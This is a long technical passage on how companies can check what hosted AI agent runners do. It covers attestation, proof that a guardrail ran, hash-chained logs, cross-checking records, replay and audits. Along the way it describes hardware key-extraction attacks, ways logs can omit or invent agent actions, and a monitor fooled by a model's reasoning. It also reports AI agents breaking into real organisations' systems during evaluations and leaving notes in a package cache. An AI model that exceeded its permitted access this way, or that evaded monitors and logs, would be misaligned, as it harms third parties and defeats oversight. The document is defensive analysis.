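Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They assumed an attacker who can read, change or drop any message on the network. The proof shows that if a user accepts Omega's report, a genuine Omega system computed the result for that user's request, and the attacker learned neither the request nor the result. The proof also assumes that the attestation hardware works correctly.

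The Omega paper also compares the system with containers, ordinary VMs and a confidential VM for each agent. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Omega started an agent 181 times as fast as a new confidential VM, or in about 0.1 seconds, and used less than a tenth of the memory. Each turn of the agent's loop was 5% to 20% faster than with separate confidential VMs. Omega was on average 7% slower than ordinary VMs and 36% slower than containers, both of which are unprotected, so the paper's claim to match the performance of non-confidential systems is overstated.

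In a simulation with 10,000 agents and about a million requests, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds for a separate confidential VM, more than 20 times as long as with containers. Omega's delays were close to those of containers.

The prototype ran without the privilege levels or the measured startup sequence, and the response times exclude the time spent on measurements. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's duration. This makes the speed plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the barriers between the levels hold when an agent attacks them.

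### What changes after the measurement

Attestation is harder for an agent than for most server software because the agent writes new code during the session. The company can approve the shell, Git and the test program in advance, but not a script that the agent will write after reading a ticket.

| Event | Effect on the next signed report |
|---|---|
| An administrator replaces the harness before startup | The harness measurement no longer matches |
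| An intruder exploits a flaw in the approved kernel after startup | Usually none |
| The agent writes a script and runs it | Usually none |
| A customer hides instructions in a ticket | None, or a new hash for the input, as with any other ticket |
| The ticket vendor changes its tool server | None, unless that server also provides attestation |

A hash of the input can later prove which ticket the agent received, but the verifier cannot use it to tell a harmless ticket from a hostile one. NVIDIA similarly excludes two cases in which the approved program is running but is itself the problem: flaws in the code inside the protected area, and applications that write the customer's data to their own logs.

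Omega requires tools to be measured, but this works only for tools whose operators can provide evidence. The ticket vendor in the example runs its tool server on ordinary machines, so the company can confirm that it has reached the right server but not what software is running there. The same is true of the package registries and the code host.

Omega's policy check on tool calls can still limit what unmeasured code does. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to add a back door to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. A policy can stop this by limiting which files the agent may write to, even if no one recognises the back door. Since Omega measures the policy too, a user can verify which rules applied to a task. The company has to write rules that anticipate what could go wrong.

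A stricter approach is to check new code immediately before it runs. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) proposes this for AI workflows made up of separate steps. Developers compile each step to WebAssembly, a program format that lists every outside function a program can call. A gate checks this list and a signed certificate, and rejects any program that could open a file or network connection itself. An accepted program can only return a request for an action, which a separate interpreter allows or refuses.

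In McCann's tests of four such programs, the check took about 40 microseconds. The approach could suit a narrow task such as updating a ticket's status, but it fits code maintenance less well because compilers, package managers and test suites need to open files and start other programs. The interpreter would have to grant so much access that the approach would have the same difficulty as any other policy check.

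### Proving that a guardrail ran

Attestation can still show that a particular check applied to whatever came later. The company needs this because its trust model assumes that the provider's harness checks for approval before it sends a command to the runner. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a similar purpose. It addresses the case where a developer claims that an agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe requests or replies, and users want evidence of this without seeing the developer's private code.

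The developer puts the open-source guardrail in a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a TEE, which measures it. The private agent loads afterwards, and its inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. For a user's message *x* and the agent's reply *r*, the TEE signs a document containing the measurement of the wrapper, *m*, and the value

*d* = hash(*x*, *r*).

The user computes the expected *m* from the published source code and *d* from the conversation, then checks that both match the attestation and that its signature is valid. If so, the reply came through the published wrapper.

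Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw agents that used GPT-5.1, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used two guardrails, one for harmful content and one for false claims. When they tampered with the system, the check caught a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the signed document in all 100, and a changed reply in all 100. These results confirm that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but they do not measure how hard it is to get an unsafe reply past the guardrail.

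Replies and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE than outside it. Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and a user could verify the document in about five milliseconds. Because the whole guardrail system had to fit in memory, it needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, when a smaller one at $0.0104 would otherwise have been enough.

Jin and colleagues stress that proving a guardrail is running does not prove that the agent is safe. Their content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and find harmful replies that it accepts. The signed document would still be valid whether the guardrail made a mistake or the developer evaded it.

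The agent is another weak point because it loads after the measurement. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail and still obtain a valid signature. Jin and colleagues suggest letting only prompts and other non-executable material load after the measurement. The example agent has to run commands, so its provider would need to run them in a separate sandbox that cannot interfere with the wrapper.

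The experiment also relied on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. That is reasonable for a user who distrusts the agent's developer but trusts Amazon. The attestation would not protect a company from Amazon itself, because Amazon both ran the machine and vouched for it. The wrapper also called outside services for the model's replies. Users can see which services in its public code, but they must decide for themselves whether to trust them.

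### Attesting an agent's actions

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "attestation" to mean a signed account of what an agent does. Their system, AEGIS, is meant to detect when an agent with valid credentials on a shared scientific computing cluster has come under an attacker's control, for example through a prompt injection.

Before a job starts, AEGIS receives a profile of which files, network destinations and tools the agent may use, how long it may run, and how data may move between projects. A collector on each machine uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs in the kernel, to record when the agent opens files, transfers data, makes connections or starts programs. The collector signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, once a second by default. If the evidence violates the profile, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its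 access to files, suspend it or end it.

A behavior profile can catch some of what measurements miss. If a new script from the example agent contacted an unknown server, the connection would violate the profile even though nobody had measured the script. AEGIS also compares agents with each other and raises an alert if one reads a file soon after another wrote it. The OpenAI agents that left notes in a package cache used this kind of channel.

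Li and colleagues tested four types of attack on a real machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12. It took about half a second, which reflects the test design, since each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting period. The median amount of data that left before detection was at most 519 bytes, but this figure depends on the small amounts the test attacks tried to steal. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief could send

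100,000,000 × 0.5 / 8 = 6,250,000 bytes

in half a second. That is enough for the source code of many small projects. AEGIS therefore limits a theft in progress, and the company would still need its egress filter to prevent one.

The other results come from a controlled simulation. Three simpler defences, including a strict sandbox, each caught two of the four attacks, and a fourth defence caught none. When Li and colleagues turned off any one of four specialised checks, exactly one attack got through. Each check therefore contributes, but the checks closely match the attacks in the test, so a different type of attack could be more successful.

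AEGIS raised no false alarms across 42 actions in six harmless workflows. If the actions were independent, a true rate of about 7% would still be consistent with this result at the 95% confidence level. A code-maintenance agent performs thousands of small actions, so even a much lower rate could interrupt its work often. The monitoring also made file opening 24% slower and reading 28% slower in tests that did nothing else, so ordinary jobs would slow down less.

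The profile also has to be right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS does not treat an action as a violation if the profile permits it. For the example agent, permitted actions would include copying a settings file into a ticket.

AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy, but on a hosted runner the provider controls all three. A dishonest provider could make the collector sign a false account. The company would get stronger evidence if the collector ran inside a confidential VM, out of the agent's reach, and the verifier checked its measurement first. Omega comes closer to this, because measured software inside its confidential VM records the agents' tool calls.

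### Attacks on the hardware

All the evidence from a confidential VM depends on the processor protecting its secrets. Software attacks have sometimes broken this protection. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on the integrity of AMD's confidential VMs, and a flaw Google reported in February 2025 that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. When a manufacturer releases an update that fixes such a flaw, verifiers can refuse machines without it.

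In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use physical access. Each involves an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked against SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. SGX is an Intel technology that protects part of a program rather than a whole VM. The WireTap team then extended its method to newer DDR5 servers and called the new attack TEE.fail.

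*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that these servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who sees a pattern repeat can learn something about the data without decrypting it. The researchers used such patterns to recover secret keys. They built their set-up from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas an earlier study had estimated that a suitable one would cost about $170,000.

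On Intel machines, researchers recovered a key that let them sign false attestation reports for any processor. The machine was fully updated and Intel's attestation system rated it as fully trusted, so checking for missing updates would not have helped. On AMD machines, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with evidence from a different computer, then ran the work on a GPU without any protection.

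If the example company's runner used Intel processors, someone who had extracted such a key from one server could start an ordinary VM, sign a report with the approved measurements and the company's nonce, and ask for the repository token. The report would pass every check, and the company's verifier would release the token to a machine whose operator could read it. The key doesn't have to come from the server the company rented. On AMD hardware, an attacker who can read keys from a running VM doesn't need a false report and can wait until the genuine VM has received its secrets.

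SecurityWeek noted that the attack requires physical access to the target, and the manufacturers treat this as a reason not to defend against it. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, so the weakness will likely remain as long as these machines are in use.

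The manufacturers' position is consistent with their documents, which leave physical security to the data centre operator. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the operator, and for them, excluding physical attacks removes much of the benefit. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch most serious in blockchain networks, where strangers can join with their own hardware and have the opportunity and a financial motive to attack it. A large cloud company has locked buildings, cameras and a reputation to protect, so attackers there are more likely to work remotely, and attestation still helps against them.

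By 2026, some blockchain projects had begun to check where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe two methods: a customer can require proof that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only individually listed processors. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues had already explained that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may need to trust specific devices instead of everything a manufacturer has made.

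The example company could approve only the processors in one of the provider's data centres. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then not be enough to pass the check, provided that the check ties each report to its processor in a way the thief cannot forge. But the list of approved processors has to come from someone who knows where the machines are, usually the operator. If the provider rents space in another company's data centre, that company's staff can also reach the hardware, so the trust model should include them.

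## Records of what the runner did

Attestation gives the example company evidence about how its runner started. To find out what the runner did afterwards, such as which commands it ran and where it sent data, the company needs records, which the provider usually writes. A signed log can show whether someone changed a record later, but it is much less useful for showing whether the record was complete and true when it was written.

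### A log with three entries

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the hash of entry *n* covers the previous hash, the entry's number and the event:

*h*(*n*) = hash(*h*(*n* − 1), *n*, event).

Suppose the example runner logs three events. The hashes below are illustrative, and real ones are much longer.

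| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent runs the tests, and one fails | 0000 | 3f2a |
| 2 | Agent deletes the failing test | 3f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | Agent runs the tests, and all pass | 91c7 | d04e |

An administrator later changes entry 2 to "Agent repairs the date function". The new text has the hash b86d, which does not match the stored 91c7. If the administrator replaces 91c7 with b86d, entry 3 still contains the old value. If they also recalculate entry 3, the chain is consistent again, but it now ends in 5e19 instead of d04e.

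A digital signature on the last hash stops anyone without the signing key from rewriting the chain undetected, because they cannot sign 5e19. The provider normally has the key, so the company should also collect the latest hash regularly and keep its own copy. According to *aiAuthZ*, only an outside copy can expose someone who rewrites the whole chain. The copy also exposes someone who removes entry 3, which checking the chain alone would miss because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

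*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a chain that depends on a secret key. The test applied five kinds of tampering, including changing, deleting, reordering and forging entries, 100 times each to ten-entry logs. The chain exposed all 500 attempts. However, the attacker never had the key and deleted entries only from the middle, so the test did not cover a provider that rewrites its own log or cuts off the end.

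### What a valid log can leave out

Suppose the agent uploads a file to a stranger between entries 2 and 3, and the runner doesn't record it. The log still has the same three entries and hashes, so every check succeeds. If the last test run fails but the runner writes "all pass", the chain protects that false statement from later changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident log, which protects the events that reach the recorder but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event reaches it.

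*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signing a log cannot show that the log is complete. Two histories can have identical logs even if the agent followed the rules in the first, and in the second also broke a rule and left that action out. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can never confirm that the agent followed the rules.

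In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with aider, a coding harness. They gave aider a hash chain and made it falsify its record in 28 runs. In half, it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also lose events when nobody is dishonest. The harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several calls at once, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. As a result, the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the study examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

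Reading a record carefully does not reliably show whether someone has changed it. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three models whether someone had changed them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

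### A signer the agent cannot reach

Tracekit Box, the open-source system for containing hostile code, reduces the risk that an agent will act without leaving a record. Everything that leaves its VM must pass through a few controlled exits on the host, which Ghosh calls doors. At each door, a program on the host describes the requested action to the signer, which allows or refuses it and adds a signed entry to the log. The VM has no connection to the signer or its key, so an agent that stays inside the VM can't forge entries or stop the signer from writing them.

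| Door | What the system guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The signer decides on each command that the host sends to the VM before it starts | A command can start other programs, which the signer does not see |
| Connections | The signer or the host program decides on each connection before it opens | An allowed host can receive any data and pass it on |
| Secrets | The real value goes only to named hosts, in one part of the request | An allowed host can receive harmful requests made with the secret |
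| File changes | The signer decides on each file before the system writes any of them to the repository | If writing fails halfway, the system doesn't undo the files already written |

When the job ends, the system exports the log as a single file. Anyone can check this file offline for later changes.

Ghosh also tried to make missing entries visible, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether an event didn't happen or just wasn't recorded. If the signer stops responding, the system refuses every further command and connection. If the system cannot save an entry that a reviewer would need, such as one recording the use of a secret, it stops the VM and records the gap.

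Besides the 13 end-to-end checks, Ghosh reports a demonstration run whose 102 signed entries passed verification. He also tested the system's parsers, the parts that interpret incoming data, by feeding them large amounts of malformed input. Fifteen such tests found nine flaws, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real secret to the wrong site while the log, though correctly signed and complete, named only the approved site.

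In all the runs Ghosh reports, the signer used the same account as the host program, so any other process on that account could have forged entries. The exported file also cannot prove that the job ran in a Tracekit Box VM. The log is complete only because the VM has no other exit, which a reader has to take on trust. The example company could remove some of the need for trust by running the signer on its own machine, but the current version requires the signer and the VM to be on the same host.

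### Comparing records that different parties write

A second record can fill these gaps if the runner cannot write to it. Dai and colleagues made one by monitoring the two things a harness cannot avoid doing, calling the model and acting on the machine. A separate process logged every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared this log with the harness's record. Entries found only in the separate log had been omitted from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered.

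In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the rules set beforehand flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless condition, and the researchers had to add exceptions. A company should expect to make similar adjustments for its own harness before it can rely on the alarms.

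The researchers ran the sandbox themselves and could have altered the outside log, so they also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test. Every copy matched the log. The example company can use this check if it buys the model from a company that doesn't operate the runner. If one provider supplies both, it writes both records, so comparing them isn't an independent check.

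Two records can also agree on something false. In another experiment, a program changed the output of a failing test to a pass before the output reached the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. Only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, showed the failure, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. On a hosted runner, the provider controls the exit codes too, so the example company still has to rerun important tests on its own machine.

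Suppose the company runs its own credential proxy and buys the model from a separate vendor. At the end of a day, the company compares three records of the agent's pushes.

| Time | Branch | Provider's runner log | Company's proxy log | Code host's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | `agent/215` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10:25 | `agent/216` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11:15 | `agent/217` | No | Yes | Yes |
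| 14:05 | `agent/218` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The code host's log confirms the 11:15 push, and the proxy's log shows that the push came over the sandbox's connection. Someone using a stolen copy of the token would have connected directly to the code host, leaving no entry in the proxy's log.

The company then asks the model's developer for its copies of the model's replies. If one of them requested the push, the provider's log is missing an entry. If none did, and the last request before 11:15 was to run the tests, then either a program in the sandbox, such as a malicious package, made the push during the tests, or someone at the provider made it from the sandbox.

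To decide between these, the company needs a list of the programs running at 11:15, which only the provider can supply. It can also install the same packages in its own sandbox and rerun the tests. A second unexplained push would suggest that a package is responsible. If there isn't one, the company learns little, because malicious code can check where it is running before it acts.

Zhao sorts claims into supported, contradicted and undecidable. Here the evidence contradicts the claim that the runner's log lists every push. The claim that the provider's staff was not involved in the push is undecidable. The company can cancel the sandbox's access and delete the branch without waiting for an answer.

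This comparison worked because the company could match the entries. Timestamps alone are often not enough to do this, since clocks differ and a program may retry a failed push. Zhao recommends giving each action an identifier that appears in every log. He also points out that one proven exception contradicts a claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any exception. For code pushes, the code host's log can supply that evidence. But if an employee of the provider copies the repository from the runner's disk, nothing reaches the proxy, the code host or the model's developer, so their records would not show it.

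### Running the work again

The company can also check a record by repeating the work, as in Vigna's cryptographic traces. However, a language model's output is usually partly random, so a second run can differ from the first.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models' outputs still vary with the randomness turned off, because computers round numbers and servers process different numbers of requests together. Rounding means that the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order a server uses can depend on how many requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that word may differ too.

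Small differences accumulate over a long task. If each step of an agent's work had a 98% chance of matching the original, the chance that all 50 steps of a task matched would be

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. The 98% is only an illustration. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a model on a local machine repeated itself exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed, but the example company cannot impose those conditions on a hosted model.

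A better approach is to treat the model's replies as recorded inputs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats a fresh call to a hosted model as a new experiment. One of the recorder's replay modes reruns the original command with the recorded replies from the model and tools. This removes the model's randomness, but it also reuses any false result that the runner put in the record. The example company should therefore reuse only the model's replies and rerun the commands on its own machine. A false test result would then show up as a difference between the record and the rerun.

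Some differences will be innocent because the outside world has changed. A package registry may offer a newer version, a customer may have edited the ticket, or a test may depend on the date. The company can reduce these differences by saving the packages and the ticket with the run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that saved responses are not enough if the agent makes a different request the second time, and that the environment must return to its original state before each attempt.

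The record may also lack something that affected the result. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports rerunning the archived code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated environment. In one version, the researchers reset the random-number generator before every recorded step. They caution that this was an experimental choice and does not show how the original system handled its random numbers.

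Duplicate execution avoids some of these problems by running the work on two runners at the same time, so both see roughly the same outside data. If each runner also calls the model separately, their outputs will often differ for harmless reasons. *AGNT2* (2026), which proposes a system for trade between agents, concludes that an auditor cannot prove such an output wrong by re-execution alone.

The example company could get a clearer comparison by running the harness itself. The harness would call the model once and send the resulting command to both runners. Times and temporary file names would still differ, so the harness would have to compare the test results and changed files instead of every character.

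Duplicate execution is suitable only for commands that stay inside the sandbox. If both runners opened a change request, the company would get two. The two providers also need to be independent, since a flaw in a cloud company that hosts both could affect both results. Duplicate execution only checks whether the work is correct, and it makes confidentiality worse because a second provider can read the source code.

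### Finding six runs among 141,006

A complete record is of little use until someone examines it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It had found all six by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

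A company with that many runs might prefer to read a random sample. If it reads *n* runs out of *N*, the chance of missing any particular run is 1 − *n*/*N*, and the chance of missing all six affected runs is approximately that number to the sixth power. With perfect reviewers and a sample of 1,000, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000 / 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. For a 95% chance, the company would need to read a fraction of

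1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.393,

or about 39% of all runs. That is roughly 55,400 transcripts. Random sampling works well for common problems, but an organisation that is worried about a few serious incidents needs to search every run for warning signs.

Real reviewers also miss some of the affected runs they read. If they recognised only half, the required share would double to about 79%. In September, Anthropic reported how one of its automated monitors would have handled the incidents. For one incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

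This suggests that reviewers should judge an agent's actions without reading its explanations. But in another incident, the monitor flagged nothing in the commands and their results, and caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm. A company should therefore have its reviewers examine the actions alone first, then read the full transcript.

The July review also missed an incident that more careful reading could not have found, because the affected run was not among the 141,006 transcripts reviewed. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent's search to collect the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven affected runs.

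Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

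The scan found all four known incidents again, which is useful evidence that it works. If it had only a 50% chance of catching each one, it would find all four about 6% of the time. But its designers already knew what those four looked like, and unfamiliar kinds of incidents might be harder to catch. The example company could test its own review more fairly by having one employee plant a few harmless violations in the agent's runs without telling the reviewers what to look for.

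## Contracts, audits and the division of responsibility

When the example company's review finds a violation, the company has to know which safeguards it was responsible for, and it may need logs or help that only the provider can supply. Contracts and published policies settle some of this in advance. They can give the company a right to information it could not get by testing, and a claim for money if the provider breaks a promise, but they can't stop an attack.

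### What three providers leave to the customer

The table lists the customer's duties in three shared-responsibility documents. Anthropic's applies when the customer hosts the sandbox. Alibaba Cloud's *Shared Responsibility* applies to FC Agent Sandbox, a hosted service. The third is from Modal, an independent company that rents out sandboxes and other computing power.

| Area | Anthropic (self-hosted sandbox) | Alibaba Cloud | Modal |
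|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate tools and untrusted workloads from each other | Use a separate sandbox or working directory for each task | Run untrusted code only in the isolated products Modal provides |
| Software | Harden the sandbox image | Pin versions, check sources and patch | Patch images, dependencies and code |
| Secrets | Store, rotate and revoke the service key | Use short-lived credentials with narrow permissions | Rotate secrets and keep them away from untrusted code |
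| Network | Restrict outbound traffic | Control which networks the sandbox can reach and protect its public ports | Choose which endpoints to expose, and restrict outbound traffic |
| Data | Retain, redact or delete session content | Remove secrets and private data from logs and output | Back up stored data and check the backups |

Alibaba Cloud, Modal and Anthropic all leave the customer responsible for the software in the sandbox, the secrets it can reach and its network access. They differ mainly on isolation. Alibaba Cloud and Modal commit to isolating sandboxes from one another, whereas Anthropic's responsibility ends at the boundary of a self-hosted sandbox.

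Alibaba Cloud also lists eight "shared risks", including leaked credentials, malicious packages and misuse of the network. It only asks the customer to identify these risks and gives itself no task in the list, although the heading suggests that both parties deal with them. The example company should look for gaps like this one, where each party could reasonably expect the other to act.

Once a fix is available, Modal aims to apply it within 24 hours for critical vulnerabilities and within a week for high-severity ones, according to its published deadlines. If a critical flaw became public ten days before anyone released a fix, Modal's hosts could stay exposed for 11 days without missing the deadline. A customer can't check from inside a microVM whether Modal met the deadline, so it would have to ask Modal for evidence.

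Modal keeps sandbox logs for one day on its Starter plan and 30 days on its Team plan. That may be too short for incidents involving agents, which can take months to come to light. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. On either plan, the relevant logs would have been gone by then. The example company should export its logs as the agent works, or pay for longer storage.

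### When the customer's runner is external to the provider

A self-hosted sandbox is the mirror image of a hosted runner. The customer's runner is external to Anthropic, so Anthropic has to rely on a machine that it doesn't control. Anthropic lists four things it cannot do for the customer in this case:

- know that the customer's service key has leaked, although it can detect unusual patterns of use
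- verify the customer's sandbox image or worker program
- isolate the tools inside the sandbox from one another
- enforce limits on how long the customer keeps session content

A thief with the service key could receive tasks meant for the company's worker and return false output to the model. Anthropic checks the key on every request, so revoking it blocks the thief's next request, but the company has to notice the theft first.

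A setting that Anthropic enforces can provide less protection when the agent's code runs on someone else's machine. Anthropic hosts memory stores, which keep information for agents to use across sessions, and customers can attach a store as read-only. Anthropic then rejects any changes to its own copy, but the agent can still change the working copy in the sandbox with a shell command, and later steps in that session may read the changed version. An investigator who examined only Anthropic's copy would not see what the agent had read.

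### An open endpoint at Modal

Modal's division of duties was hard to apply in July 2026, when the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used a sandbox on Modal's platform as a base. Modal said a customer had deployed an application designed to compile and run code from anyone on the internet, at a public address with no login. The agents' code ran inside that customer's container and, according to Modal, affected no other customer.

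Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* described Modal as the second company the agents had hacked, but also quoted Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the platform "was not compromised in any way". Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face soon edited its own report to agree with him. The edit adds little independent support for Bubna's claim, because Hugging Face presumably had to rely on Modal for information about Modal's hosts. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that tracks the corrections, reports that Hugging Face also said on 30 July that an unknown third party had deployed the application.

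"Not compromised" means that the agents did not break out of the container, take over Modal's systems or reach other customers' work. It does not rule out misuse of the platform. Modal's isolation protected Modal and its other customers, but it could not protect Hugging Face, which the agents could attack over the network from inside the container.

Several parties could have prevented this use of the sandbox. OpenAI could have contained its agents. The customer could have required a login or restricted outbound traffic, and Modal's document makes the customer responsible for both. Modal could have refused to host a service that runs strangers' code without a login. It says public access without a login is never the default, and it now lists a setting that blocks public endpoints without a login across a customer's workspace.

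Modal might also have noticed the attack. According to the blog post, the agents ran their first root-level command on an outside sandbox on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. If this was the sandbox at Modal, anyone monitoring its outbound traffic had about two days to act. However, such monitoring would also let Modal see more of its customers' work.

Modal's customer had the simplest remedy but little reason to use it, because Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. A provider can change the rules for all its customers at once, including careless ones, so a strict default would probably protect outsiders better than listing the customer's duties in a table. The example company could end up in the same position as Modal's customer if it let its agent open a public test server and forgot about it.

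### What a SOC 2 report tests

An audit report gives a customer evidence beyond the provider's own claims. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent auditor examines a service company's controls, such as its rules for giving staff access to customer data, under a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a single date, while a Type II report tests whether they worked throughout a period, usually three to 12 months.

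According to E2B's *Security and compliance*, the company issues a bridge letter when the audit period ends to cover the gap until the next report. The provider's management normally writes such a letter, without new tests by the auditor.

Auditors usually test samples, so a control can fail occasionally without appearing in the report. Suppose a provider is slow to remove the access of 2% of departing employees, and the auditor checks 25 departures at random. The chance that the sample contains no failure is

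0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60,

or 60%. Both figures are illustrative.

A SOC 2 audit always covers security. The provider decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). Modal (2025) announced that it had completed a Type II audit against criteria that include security and availability. A company worried about false test results should check whether the provider's audit covers processing integrity, although an audit that does would not verify any particular test run.

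E2B acknowledges that SOC 2 does not certify a product. A SOC 2 auditor doesn't normally put a hostile agent in a microVM to see whether it can escape. Some of that work belongs in a penetration test, which E2B commissions separately. A SOC 2 report on the runner also doesn't show whether the model obeys instructions in a ticket or whether the customer's token grants too much access. The auditor's conclusions usually assume that customers operate certain controls themselves. Even a flawless report on Modal would not have revealed the open endpoint, because the application belonged to a customer.

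The company must also check which systems the report covers. E2B's hosted sandboxes run on Google Cloud, so a customer may need Google's report as well. If the customer runs E2B's sandboxes in its own cloud account, E2B's report covers the software and control plane, but the customer is still responsible for the account.

Providers sometimes restrict the tests that customers could run to fill these gaps. E2B's terms require written consent before any test against its service, and Modal asks security researchers to use a workspace with a special name. The example company should get written permission for its egress tests, ideally in the contract.

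### A standard written for agents

AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company for the security and reliability of AI agents, addresses some of what SOC 2 omits. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the standard's consortium, describes it as having more than 50 safeguards in six areas, with outside tests every quarter and certification every year. Frequent tests make sense because a new model or harness can change how an agent behaves.

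The automation company UiPath announced its AIUC-1 certification in March 2026 (BriefGlance, *UiPath Sets AI Security Bar with First-of-its-Kind Agent Certification*, 2026). Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, followed in May after an assessment by the audit firm Schellman. Intercom, which sells customer-service agents, has also obtained the certification (Candebat, *Intercom achieves AIUC-1 certification*). In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry.

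These three certificates cover agents, but a company that rents a sandbox needs evidence about the runner. AIUC also has a possible conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Its founders argue that the insurance encourages strict assessment, since AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes damage. That is plausible, but published test results would be stronger evidence.

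### What DORA requires of financial firms

If the example company were a bank in the European Union, the law would require many of its contract terms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It regulates their use of outside technology providers and would almost certainly cover a hosted runner. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with the law, whatever work it outsources.

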